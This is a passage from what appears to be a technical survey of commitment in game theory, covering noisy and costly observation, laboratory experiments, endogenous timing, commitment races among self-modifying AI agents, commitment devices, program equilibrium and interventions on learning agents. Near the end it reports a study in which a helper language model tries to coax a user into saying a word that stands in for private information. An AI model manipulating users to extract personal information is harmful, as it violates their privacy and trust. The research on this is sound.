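If p is below ½, a follower who sees nothing expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. The change at ½ is abrupt because T gives the leader exactly 1 more than B against either reply. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, a version of quantity competition, the leader gets 6 in the only equilibrium in pure policies if p is at most ⅔ and 7 if p is at least ¾, but no such equilibrium exists between those values.

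### When looking costs something

In the high-commitment equilibrium of the noisy game, the follower gets 18/11, the same payoff it would get by ignoring the signal and always playing R. The follower therefore gains nothing by observing the signal, which is a problem for any commitment that takes effort to check.

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) studies a game in which the follower can see the leader's action perfectly, but only by paying a cost c. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that the value of commitment is lost in every pure equilibrium of this game, however small the cost. This is because a follower who is certain of the leader's action has no reason to pay, and a leader who expects not to be observed plays T.

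Mixed policies again allow other outcomes. If c is below ⅔, the leader-follower game has three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Leader plays B | Follower looks | If it doesn't look | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | never | never | L | 2 | 1 |
| Low commitment | c/2 | half the time | L | 2 | 1 − c/2 |
| High commitment | 1 − c | half the time | R | 3 | 2 − 2c |

In the last row, looking is worth the cost because the leader sometimes plays T. The follower gets 1 + (1 − c) − c = 2 − 2c by looking and 2(1 − c) by playing R without looking. The leader gets 3 from B. From T it gets 2 if the follower looks and 4 if it doesn't, which also averages 3. The observation cost therefore reduces only the follower's payoff. Since the leader gains 1 and the follower bears the cost, the leader would do well to offer to cover it or to supply the proof itself.

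This solution doesn't work in every game. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, including competition in quantities and in prices, a small observation cost gives the same equilibrium payoffs as no observation. Take, for example, the quantity game from the discussion of leadership, in which the price is 12 minus total output. Whatever the probability that the follower looks, the leader's expected profit is a strictly concave function of its output, so it has a single best output. The leader therefore won't randomise, and the follower, knowing the output in advance, has no reason to look. Each firm earns 16, as in simultaneous play, whereas the leader would earn 18 if its output were visible.

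Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value if players are not fully rational and choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always, as in the logit equilibrium. The leader's output is then uncertain, so the follower learns something by looking. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the second mover in a contest choose how precise a signal to buy. He proves that a mixed equilibrium exists that fully preserves the value of commitment and in which the first mover earns more than it would if the second mover saw its action for free. Results about costly observation therefore don't carry over from one kind of game to another, and an analyst has to check whether the leader could be willing to randomise.

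### Learning the rule from a record

The 11/3 in the first table is based on the assumption that the follower knows the leader's probabilities exactly. In practice, the follower has to infer them from behaviour, as attackers do when they study patrols. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) considers Nash equilibrium, or perhaps correlated equilibrium, a more natural prediction when the attacker can't watch the defender. He studies cases in which the attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others.

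A short record changes which mixture is best for the leader. Suppose the follower watches the leader for 30 days, takes the observed share of T as the true one, and plays R unless it has seen T more than 20 times. If the leader plays T with probability ⅔, the count exceeds 20 43% of the time, and the leader's expected payoff is 2.80. If the leader plays T with probability ½, the count exceeds 20 about 2% of the time, and the expected payoff is 3.46. The leader should therefore choose a probability well away from the point where the follower switches, and even further away when the record is shorter.

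This follower is naive, since it looks only at the record and doesn't consider what the leader would want to do. A fully rational follower who was sure of the leader's probabilities would attribute an unusual record to chance, just as Bagwell's follower dismisses a surprising signal, and the leader could then play T every day. Mixed commitments in security therefore depend on attackers who trust their observations more than their deductions, or who are unsure about the defender's aims.

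### Committing to a set of actions

A leader may be able to rule out some actions without committing to a single one. For example, a firm that has built a plant too expensive to leave idle has committed to a minimum output. In *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier study leaders who can commit only to certain subsets of their actions. The follower learns which subset the leader has chosen, and the leader then picks an action from it.

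In the quantity game, suppose the leader can commit either to producing less than 5 or to producing at least 5. In the first case, both firms produce 4 and the leader earns 16. In the second, the leader would like to produce less than 5 but can't, so it produces exactly 5, the follower produces 3.5, and the leader earns 17.5. If the dividing line is 6 instead, the leader can commit to producing at least 6 and earn 18. This is as much as it would earn by committing to an exact output, because it would only want to deviate by producing less.

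Bizzotto and colleagues prove that if the available subsets divide the leader's actions into intervals, the leader's payoff always lies between what it gets in simultaneous play and what it would get with full commitment. With other subsets, the leader can get less than its lowest payoff in simultaneous play. The following game shows one way this can happen. The leader chooses low, middle or high.

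| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | ½, 1 | 3/2, 0 |
| High | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In simultaneous play, the leader never chooses high, because middle is always better. The follower answers both low and middle with L, so the only equilibrium is (low, L), which gives the leader 2. Suppose instead that the leader must first commit either to middle or to "anything but middle". Committing to middle gives it ½. If it rules out middle, (low, L) is still an equilibrium, but so is (high, R), because high is now the leader's best response to R. This second equilibrium gives the leader only 1. Ruling out middle can therefore hurt the leader, because it gives the follower a reason to believe the leader might play high.

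Bizzotto and colleagues also apply their results to a mediator who tells the follower something about the leader's action. Coarse observation is closely related to partial commitment, because a follower who is told only "at least 5" or "less than 5" is in much the same position as one whose leader has committed to that range.

### Experiments with noisy signals

Theory does not settle whether people dismiss surprising signals, as Bagwell's follower does, or take them at face value. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested this on students in Berlin. The leader's payoffs in their experiment were those of the leader-follower game multiplied by 1.60 German marks. The follower's payoffs differed from those in the leader-follower game, but its best reply was still different for each of the leader's actions.

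In the noisy versions, the leader wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower saw the outside, made their decision, and only then opened the envelope. Three sessions had 20 pairs and five rounds each, and another had 11 pairs and ten rounds. Players kept their roles and never met the same opponent twice. The table shows how many leaders chose the commitment action, which corresponds to B.

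| Signal | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong 1% of the time | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10% noise, most leaders began by playing as Bagwell's equilibrium predicts, but moved towards commitment with experience. Leaders who discovered that followers believed the signals had good reason to commit. In the pure equilibrium, followers should ignore the signal and always give the reply that corresponds to L. After a signal that the leader had committed, they gave that reply in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), slightly less often than followers who saw the leader's action for certain (10.4%).

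The figure without noise is the strangest, because commitment should have been easiest there. Huck and Müller suspect that these players understood the game after two rounds and varied their choices out of boredom. Only three of the 23 decisions not to commit came from leaders whom a follower had punished for committing. The difference between the results with a perfect signal and with 1% noise may therefore reflect the players' attention more than the effect of noise on what followers observed.

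Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have learned the high-commitment equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds fit that equilibrium, but they also fit a simpler account in which followers just believe the signal. In our version of the game with 10% noise, a leader facing such a follower gets 2.8 from B and 2.2 from T, so it should always play B. To tell the two accounts apart, we would need to know how often followers reply to "t" with R, but few followers in the experiment received the corresponding signal in the last rounds. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

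The result may not extend to games with more choices. In *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?*, a survey of experiments on quantity competition, Hildenbrand (2010) reports that the prediction that leaders benefit from commitment was nearly perfect in noisy games with two actions per player, but not in a noisy game with 20 actions per player, run by Güth and colleagues in 2006. Noise is probably not the main reason, because play also departed from theory in experiments by Huck and colleagues in 2001, where followers saw the leader's output exactly and players chose among 13 outputs. Leaders who faced a new opponent each round mostly produced less than theory predicts, and followers typically produced more.

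### Does order matter when nobody sees the moves?

If only information matters, moving first should give no advantage when the second player can't see the first player's move. The graph has no arrow between the two decisions whichever player moves first, so the equilibria are the same. Experimenters test this by having players move in an order that everyone knows, without telling later players what earlier ones did.

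The question bears on Huck and Müller's results because their followers knew that the leader had already moved, and this knowledge alone might have made them defer to the leader. Müller tested and rejected this explanation in *The quality of the signal matters*, finding that the earlier results were due to the quality of the signal, not the players' knowledge of the timing. He also found further evidence that knowing the order of moves, without seeing them, can't induce play that isn't an equilibrium.

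That finding does not rule out that the order of moves matters in games with several equilibria, where it might help players settle on one. Suppose two firms each have their own technical standard, and each must choose one of the two standards without seeing the other's choice. If they choose the same standard, the firm it belongs to gets 3 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0, so matching on either standard is an equilibrium. If both firms know that the first chose yesterday, the second may assume that the first picked its own standard and choose it too, and the first may count on this. In that case, the first firm gets 3 even though the second never saw its choice.

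Huck and Müller suggest that timing can select equilibria in this way, in favour of the first mover, and cite Amnon Rapoport's 1997 study of the order of play in strategically equivalent games. Roberto Weber, Colin Camerer and Marc Knez (2004) looked for effects beyond equilibrium selection by varying the order of unseen moves in ultimatum bargaining and in "weak link" coordination games, where the lowest choice in a group limits everyone's payoff. The order slightly affected behaviour in both.

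Only information therefore affects the set of equilibria, but the order of moves may influence which equilibrium people play. The arrows in a causal game can't represent this effect, but an analyst can include it in the assumption about equilibrium selection. The leader-follower game with unseen moves has only one equilibrium, so a leader who moves first can expect a payoff of 2, the same as one who moves at the same time as the follower.

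## When several agents can commit

So far only one agent has been able to commit. If several can, each may want to commit before the others, and a commitment that would benefit an agent if no one else committed can be disastrous when others commit too.

### Who commits first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight.

| | Swerve | Straight |
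|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, so they crash 1% of the time, and each driver's expected payoff is −0.1.

A driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 1, because the other then does better by swerving. If both commit at the same moment, each gets −10. In the mechanised graph, the two commitments remove the arrows into both rules, so neither rule depends on anything.

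Suppose that before the game each driver can either commit to going straight or wait, and that a driver who waits sees what the other did. If both wait, they play the third equilibrium.

| | Commit | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| Wait | −1, 1 | −0.1, −0.1 |

This is another game of Chicken. If nothing distinguishes the drivers, the natural prediction is the symmetric equilibrium, in which each commits with probability 11/101. They then crash in 2/101 of cases, and each gets about −0.2. Each driver would like to be the only one able to commit, but the risk of a crash roughly doubles when both can.

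### Choosing when to move

Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, modelled firms that choose when to move. The journal version appeared in 1990. It contains two models:

- *Observable delay*. Each firm announces whether it will act in period one or period two. Both learn the announcements before choosing their quantities or prices.
- *Action commitment*. Each firm either fixes its quantity or price in period one, without knowing whether the other is doing the same, or waits until period two and sees what the other did.

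In the quantity game used earlier, the price is 12 minus total output, and a firm earns 18 as leader, 9 as follower and 16 if both move together. Under observable delay, each firm does better to announce period one whatever the other announces, so each produces 4 in period one. In the earlier price game, following pays best and moving together pays worst, so the firms want to move in different periods, and each would like the other to go first.

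In *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005) tested observable delay in the laboratory. Theory predicted that both firms would produce in period one, but many of the subjects chose period two.

Action commitment is riskier because a firm fixes its output before it knows whether it is leading. If both commit to the leader's output of 6, the price falls to zero and neither earns anything. The game has three equilibria in pure policies. In two of them, one firm commits to 6 and the other waits. In the third, both commit to 4, but committing to 4 is weakly dominated by waiting, which is just as good if the other firm waits or commits to 4 and better if it commits to anything else. Hamilton and Slutsky therefore expected one firm to lead, but their model doesn't determine which.

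To answer that question, van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, compared the risks for firms with different costs. Suppose one firm pays 1 per unit and the other pays nothing, and each either commits to its best output as leader or waits. The high-cost firm's payoff comes first:

| | Low-cost firm commits | Low-cost firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost firm commits | −2.50, 3.25 | 12.50, 12.25 |
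| High-cost firm waits | 5.06, 21.13 | 11.11, 18.78 |

The high-cost firm gains by committing only if it thinks the probability that the other will commit is below 15.5%. For the low-cost firm, the limit is 20.7%. Because the low-cost firm can tolerate a higher risk that the other also commits, the equilibrium in which it leads is *risk dominant*. This two-by-two comparison can be misleading when firms may commit to any output, so van Damme and Hurkens also analysed the full game and reached the same result.

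In experiments on quantity competition, however, one firm rarely leads, and firms often produce the simultaneous-move quantities. *Randomized Strategy Equilibrium and Simultaneous-Move Outcome in the Action Commitment Game* (Matsumura, Murooka and Ogawa, 2009) offers an explanation based on a small cost of moving early. This cost eliminates the equilibrium in which both firms commit to 4, since either could save the cost by waiting, but it creates a mixed equilibrium. In our quantity game, with a cost of about 0.16, each firm commits half the time, to an output of 4.5. As the cost shrinks to zero, both firms almost always commit, to an output close to 4, so the simultaneous-move outcome is less fragile than the pure equilibria alone suggest.

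### Committing too soon

These firms know the payoffs, so they know what they want to commit to. An agent racing to commit first may have to do so before it knows this. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences, can get caught in races to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can be disastrous. Such agents don't care whether someone maliciously brought about their situation, so they give way to anyone who has already committed, which makes it advantageous to commit first. Kokotajlo is concerned with AI systems that can modify themselves.

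Chicken shows why an agent might knowingly commit too soon. Suppose the other driver is stubborn with probability s and will go straight whatever happens. A driver with time to find out commits against a flexible opponent and swerves for a stubborn one, which gives it 1 − 2s on average. But if a flexible opponent would use that time to commit, a driver who stops to find out always has to swerve, and gets −1. Committing immediately gives

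$$(1-s)\cdot 1+s\cdot(-10)=1-11s$$

which is better than −1 if s is below 2/11. With s = 0.15, committing immediately gives −0.65. The driver crashes 15% of the time and is still right to race, although without a race it would have got 0.7.

*The Commitment Races problem* opens with a note calling its claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", though Kokotajlo later added that they had stood the test of time. Intelligence helps agents avoid the danger only if it gives them some way to change the game. One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see the danger and avoid it, but the driver in the example knows the odds exactly.

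*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent could avoid being influenced by another agent's commitments by making its own before simulating that agent. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The post still claims that if the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly, the scheme can keep the conflict from escalating to disaster. In Chicken, ignoring the other driver's commitment works for one driver, but if both do it they crash.

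A mandatory delay before commitments become binding could also help. Two drivers who had both announced they would go straight would learn of the clash while they could still back down. This would prevent crashes caused by ignorance of the other's commitment, but each driver would still want the other to back down.

### Commitments that depend on the other agent

An agent can also make its commitment depend on what the other does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives Alice and Bob −1 each and mutual defection gives them −2 each, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player −5. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out, no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Bob defects whether Alice commits to cooperating or to defecting.

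The framework of Mishra and colleagues can represent a conditional commitment, although they discuss only unconditional ones. For a conditional commitment by Alice, the intervention replaces her rationality relation with a fixed function of Bob's rule:

$$\pi^1=f(\pi^2)$$

The arrow from Bob's rule to Alice's remains, but Alice's rule no longer has to be a best response.

If only Alice commits, and she commits to doing whatever Bob's rule does, Bob gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so he cooperates. Alice can do better by committing to cooperate with probability ¾ if Bob cooperates and to defect otherwise. Bob then gets −2 either way. If he breaks the tie in her favour by cooperating, she gets −¾.

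*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a player making a threat must commit to a conditional choice, and to Nigel Howard's 1971 book on *metagames*. In Howard's games, only one player at a time can condition on the other's action.

If both players make conditional commitments, their rules have to satisfy two equations, $\pi^1=f^1(\pi^2)$ and $\pi^2=f^2(\pi^1)$. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, show that these equations can have several solutions or none. If Alice and Bob both commit to matching the other's action, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their commitments don't determine which. If Alice commits to matching Bob's action and Bob commits to doing the opposite of Alice's, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments.

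Letting the players randomise doesn't always help. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each shop's price would have to be $50 below the other's, which is impossible.

### Devices that always give an answer

Kalai and colleagues solve this problem by making each commitment depend on the other player's *commitment*, not on the action that results from it. They call a commitment of this kind a *device*. If $D_i$ is the set of devices available to player i and S is the set of action pairs, the rules of the commitment game must include a function

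$$R:D_1\times D_2\to S$$

that gives exactly one pair of actions for every pair of devices. Any device that would leave a gap is inadmissible. A newspaper could enforce this by accepting only advertisements that determine a selling price for every advertisement a competitor might place. "We will undercut any *posted* price by $50" is admissible. If both shops post $500 and make this promise, both sell at $450.

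In a mechanised graph, each agent has an extra variable for its device, and arrows run from both devices to both decision rules. No arrows remain between the decision rules, so the problematic loop is gone. The agents choose their devices simultaneously.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate, defect, or commit to the device "cooperate if and only if the other player has made this same commitment". The device can detect whether the other player has committed, but not which action an uncommitted player will take.

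| Alice's choice | Bob: conditional device | Bob: cooperate | Bob: defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional device | −1, −1 | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |
| Cooperate | −5, 0 | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Defect | −2, −2 | 0, −5 | −2, −2 |

If both players choose the conditional device, both cooperate and get −1. A player who switched to defecting would get −2, because the other's device would defect in response. The conditional device is never worse than either alternative, so it is weakly dominant. Both players defecting without commitment is still a Nash equilibrium, but their choices are weakly dominated.

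### The commitment folk theorem

In game theory, a *folk theorem* shows that a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium. The best-known ones concern repeated games, where players can punish each other later. Kalai and colleagues prove one for games played once.

For any finite two-player game, they construct a single set of devices with the following property. Take any probability distribution γ over the pairs of actions that gives each player at least the payoff to which the other can hold it:

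$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[u_i]\ \ge\ \min_{\sigma_{-i}}\max_{\sigma_i}\ u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})\qquad\text{for } i=1,2$$

Then some Nash equilibrium of the commitment game gives the players exactly the expected payoffs of γ. The distribution γ may correlate the players' actions, and participation is voluntary, since each player may still choose any action without committing. The theorem requires binding devices that read each other without error, and players must be able to randomise over these devices.

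In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can hold the other to −2 by defecting. The reachable payoffs form a region with corners (−2, −2), (−¾, −2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −¾). At (−¾, −2), Alice gets what she could get if she alone could make a conditional commitment.

In the leader-follower game, the follower can hold the leader to 2 by playing L, and the leader can hold the follower to ⅔ by playing T with probability ⅔. The corners of the set of reachable payoffs are therefore (2, ⅔), (2, 1), (3, 2) and (11/3, ⅔). The leader's highest payoff in this set is again 11/3, the value of its best mixed commitment.

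Each device in the proof has three parts: a proposed distribution over outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players propose the same distribution, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw an outcome. Otherwise both play their fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player picks its number at random, so the other can't influence the draw. Each also draws its fallback action from the mixture that holds the other to its minimum payoff. No device may react to the other player's fallback action, because a player who could see which action the other had drawn might escape the punishment.

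The construction uses infinitely many devices, but for any n, a finite set is enough to reach every suitable distribution whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. The theorem also extends to more than two players if those who punish a deviation can coordinate their actions.

### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz had proposed a similar model in 2004. In a *program equilibrium*, each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program and outputs a possibly mixed strategy. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself works like the conditional device above. Because it compares the programs' texts, it avoids the infinite loop that can occur when two programs simulate each other. However, two such programs would defect against each other if their texts differed by even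 a comma.

According to Kalai and colleagues, Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs that players can reach by randomising *independently*. The difference matters in a game where two players each fight or relinquish:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

In the best symmetric outcome, a fair coin decides which player relinquishes and which fights, and each has an expected payoff of 5. If each relinquishes independently with probability p, they sometimes both fight or both relinquish, and each player's expected payoff is 2 + 6p − 8p². Its maximum is 3⅛, at p = ⅜. Kalai and colleagues report the same two figures for a variant of this game.

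The gap arises because players randomise at different points in the two models. Tennenholtz lets programs randomise but considers only equilibria in which each player submits one program for certain. In the other model, the devices output pure actions, but players can randomise when choosing their devices, which lets them create a shared coin toss. For example, each player could submit 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. One player relinquishes if the numbers match, and the other relinquishes if they don't. If either player picks each number half the time, the result is fair whatever the other submits.

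### Revealing private information

Players can also use devices to convey information. In another example by Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies at Alice's home, at Bob's home or at a third place, with equal probability. Each player knows only whether it is at their own home. They can't communicate, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without devices, they succeed at most ⅔ of the time. With devices, each can choose a "stubborn" one, which stays at home, or a "flexible" one, which goes to the home of a stubborn partner but to the third place if the partner is flexible too. If each player chooses "stubborn" when the treasure is at their own home and "flexible" otherwise, their choices give the devices enough information to find it every time.

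Alice and Bob have no reason to mislead each other about the treasure, but players in many games do. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players who make conditional commitments after learning their private information. The reachable payoffs must be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player gains by acting as if its information were different. Each player must also get at least its minimum, given what it knows.

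DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, add devices that can reveal a player's private information only if the other player's device is suitable. They prove a folk theorem that gives sufficient conditions for *ex post efficiency* without a third-party mediator. An outcome is ex post efficient if even someone who knew all the private information could not make one player better off without making another worse off.

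A sale shows why the condition matters. Suppose an item costs its seller nothing and is worth 10 or 4 to the buyer, with equal probability, and only the buyer knows which. The seller's best price is 10, which earns 5 on average but loses the sale when the item is worth 4. If the buyer simply proved the item's value, the seller would charge that full amount. Instead, the buyer can commit to revealing the value only if the seller's device will then charge 1 less than that value. The seller earns ½ · 9 + ½ · 3 = 6 on average, the buyer always gains 1, and the sale always takes place. An unverified statement would not work, because a buyer who valued the item at 10 would claim to value it at 4.

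### Promising to pay

Players can also commit to paying each other. As Sauerberg and Oesterheld note, one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma may pay the other to cooperate. In our version, Alice can't gain by doing this alone. If she commits to cooperating with probability x, Bob requires an expected payment of 3 − 2x to cooperate. Her expected payoff is then x − 3, which is at most −2. With a conditional commitment she could get −¾, because her action would depend on his rule.

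Mutual promises work better. Suppose each player can promise, before they act, to pay the other 3.1 for cooperating. If both promise, cooperation is best for each whatever the other does, the payments cancel out, and both get −1. If only Bob promises, Alice cooperates and Bob defects, so she gets −1.9 and he gets −3.1. A player who expects the other to promise should therefore promise too, but if neither expects the other to promise, neither does, and both get −2. They can avoid this outcome by promising one after the other, because once Alice has promised, Bob does better by promising too.

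Sauerberg and Oesterheld study how hard it is to compute the best combination of actions and payments to commit to. Their results for more than two players depend on who can commit:

| Who commits | Pure actions | Mixed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Three players, one after another | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Only the leader, with two or more followers | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Only the leader, who also sends private recommendations | polynomial | polynomial |

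When three players commit to pure actions in turn, the leader can control the second player by promising the third a huge payment for punishing the second player's disobedience. The leader doesn't have to make this payment if the threat works.

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorem predicts very little because it allows almost any outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it allows mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lopsided outcomes such as (−¾, −2). Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that reaching one of these equilibria requires a high degree of coordination. They aimed to map what commitment devices make mathematically possible, and left the question of which devices are natural to later work.

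Excluding weakly dominated choices leaves only mutual cooperation in the small table above, but this result depends on the table listing so few devices. If players can also choose a device with the same content but different wording, neither version dominates the other, and players who choose different versions both defect.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that players could coordinate by talking beforehand. For example, an estate agent may have many possible contracts, and none takes effect unless the buyer and seller both sign the same one. People who can discuss which one to sign usually manage this. But talking doesn't remove conflicts over which contract to sign. Suppose Alice proposes a contract that gives her −0.8 and Bob −1.8, Bob proposes the reverse, and both defect and get −2 if they don't agree. Each would rather accept the other's contract than get −2, so each wants to be the first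 to commit to signing only their own, and the race to commit starts again over contracts.

Another answer is to restrict the devices. Kalai and colleagues suggest looking for sets of devices that lead only to efficient or fair outcomes. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* points out that, in practice, agents may be unable or unwilling to reveal their commitments or source code. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) rules out both commitment and repetition. Players' beliefs about how others would react must then come from the order of moves and what each player observes. These restrictions are enough to prevent a folk theorem.

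## Tests with simulated and learning agents

The calculations so far assume agents who reach an equilibrium by reasoning about the game. In *reinforcement learning*, agents start with arbitrary policies and adjust them by trial and error to get more reward. These agents can adapt to an unannounced intervention by responding to its effects, but only if they keep training after it. So whether an intervention works as pre-policy or post-policy depends on which agents are still learning.

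### Steering a team through one agent

In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to steer a team of learning agents towards a particular equilibrium by intervening on only one of them. Their example is two logistics companies that share a warehouse, where each can organise its space well or move goods quickly.

| | B saves space | B moves quickly |
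|---|---|---|
| A saves space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A moves quickly | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

The game has two equilibria, one where both agents save space and one where both move quickly. If a designer makes A save space, B gets 9 by doing the same and 6 by moving quickly, so B also saves space and both get 9.

The experiments used a softer intervention, in which the researchers gave the targeted agent an extra reward for an additional goal. They also trained a small neural network to guide the agent, based on its observations and its progress towards that goal. The other agents received only the reward for the team's task. They weren't told about the intervention, but they were learning alongside the targeted agent and could adapt to its behaviour. Similarly, the follower in the leader-follower game responds to the leader's rule without knowing that the leader has been promised a reward.

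The researchers used the influence diagram to predict which training methods would succeed, not to select the target. They picked one agent as the target and kept it fixed, leaving how to choose a target to future work. Without guidance, the agents' decision rules depend on each other in a cycle, so an agent that learns separately has to adapt to teammates who are also changing. Training the agents jointly deals with this, much as an analyst solves mutually dependent rules together. According to Liu and colleagues, intervening on one agent removes the cycle, so separate learning should work better too.

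That prediction needs a caveat, because the targeted agent still receives the shared task reward, which depends on what its teammates do. Its rule therefore still depends on theirs under the strategic test, and the cycle remains. The published diagrams show an idealised version of the trained agents.

The tests used two tasks, navigation with simulated particles and the card game Hanabi. Hanabi players see each other's cards but not their own, and they coordinate through hints. The additional goal in Hanabi was to follow a human convention called "5 Save". Each result is an average of five training runs.

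| Alternative method | Team's task, compared with guiding one agent | Additional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward for one agent, but no guidance network | worse | reached |
| Guidance for every agent | about the same | often missed |
| Joint training without guidance | about the same or worse | mostly missed in Hanabi |
| Two methods that steer the whole team towards the task alone | worse | not attempted |

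The main results are learning curves, which show the direction of the gains more clearly than their size. The last row is weak evidence for targeting, because the targeted agent had help from a human convention that the two rival methods lacked. The second row is a fairer comparison, since every agent received guidance towards the same goal.

Liu and colleagues also take compliance with the convention as strong evidence that the team reached the preferred Nash equilibrium. To show that it did, they would need to check whether any player could gain by switching to another policy.

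They prove that a best intervention exists if the probability of the desired outcome is *upper semicontinuous*, which roughly means that it takes the higher value wherever it jumps. If the desired outcome in the leader-follower game is that the follower plays R, this assumption requires the same favourable tie-breaking that guarantees a best mixed commitment.

### The forerunner with language models

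Several of the same researchers had tested learned pre-policy interventions a year earlier, in *Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Their algorithm searches for a rule to impose on an AI agent so that a human gets the outcome they want. It tries a rule, lets the other agents respond, estimates the probability of that outcome, and adjusts the rule accordingly.

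The method was first illustrated with agents moving on a grid, then applied to language models, where the intervention was a message added to a model's input. In a bargaining game, an assistant advised a buyer negotiating with a seller. With learned messages, the price settled near the product's cost of 40, compared with an average of 46 without them.

In the other game, a helper model answers a user's questions but tries to get the user to say "banana", which stands in for revealing personal information. An assistant model talks to the helper on the user's behalf. GPT-4 scored how informative the helper's answers were:

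| Topic | No intervention | Message written by a person | Learned message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 1.0 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Cooking | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Fitness | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Pet care | 7.6 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Average | 4.1 | 7.7 | 7.3 |

The paper gives 7.42 as the average for the human-written messages, but the four scores average 7.68. Almost all of the learned message's gain comes from science and fitness, where the helper's answers had been nearly useless. The scores don't measure whether the user kept the secret. In the paper's sample exchange, the assistant offers to say the word if the helper answers well. Nothing enforces that promise, so the experiment shows that a message can change a model's replies, but not that the promise was credible.

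The paper also proves that fixing some decision rules can create an equilibrium in a game that has none in behavioural policies. For example, suppose the forgetful spy, who hides two halves of a key on different days, must toss a coin on Monday. The spy's two rules then no longer depend on each other, and there is an equilibrium in which the spy also tosses a coin on Tuesday, the searcher picks a site at random, and the spy gets ¼.

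### Noticing an inclination before acting

Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University studies timing within a single decision. Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim, in *Counterfactual Rationality*, introduced *causal normal-form games*, which have one round, and later papers extended the approach to games with several steps. In these models, a decision unfolds in three stages:

1. Circumstances that the agent can't observe incline it towards some action.
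2. The agent notices this inclination.
3. The agent acts.

An agent can follow its inclination, ignore it and choose an action on other grounds, or take it into account when choosing. The last option is called a *counterfactual policy*, because the agent asks what each action would yield given that it was inclined towards a particular one. To estimate this, a researcher interrupts the agent just before it acts, records what it was about to do, and has it carry out a randomly chosen action instead. Averaging the payoffs for each combination of intended action x′ and executed action x gives

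$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x}\mid X=x']$$

The job-market game shows why an inclination can be useful. Suppose no worker goes to university and the firm's recruiter has a hunch about each candidate. In one version, the hunch correctly identifies a candidate's temperament 80% of the time. In the other, it is wrong 80% of the time. If the worker's rule stays fixed, the firm's expected payoff is:

| What the recruiter does | Hunch usually right | Hunch usually wrong |
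|---|---|---|
| Follows the hunch | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Ignores it and hires everyone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Knows how reliable it is and uses it accordingly | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A recruiter who ignores hunches sees no difference between the two versions. One who knows that the hunch is usually wrong does the opposite of what it suggests. The gain comes entirely from information about the candidate, so an ordinary causal game can represent it with a chance variable for the hunch and an arrow from that variable to the firm's decision.

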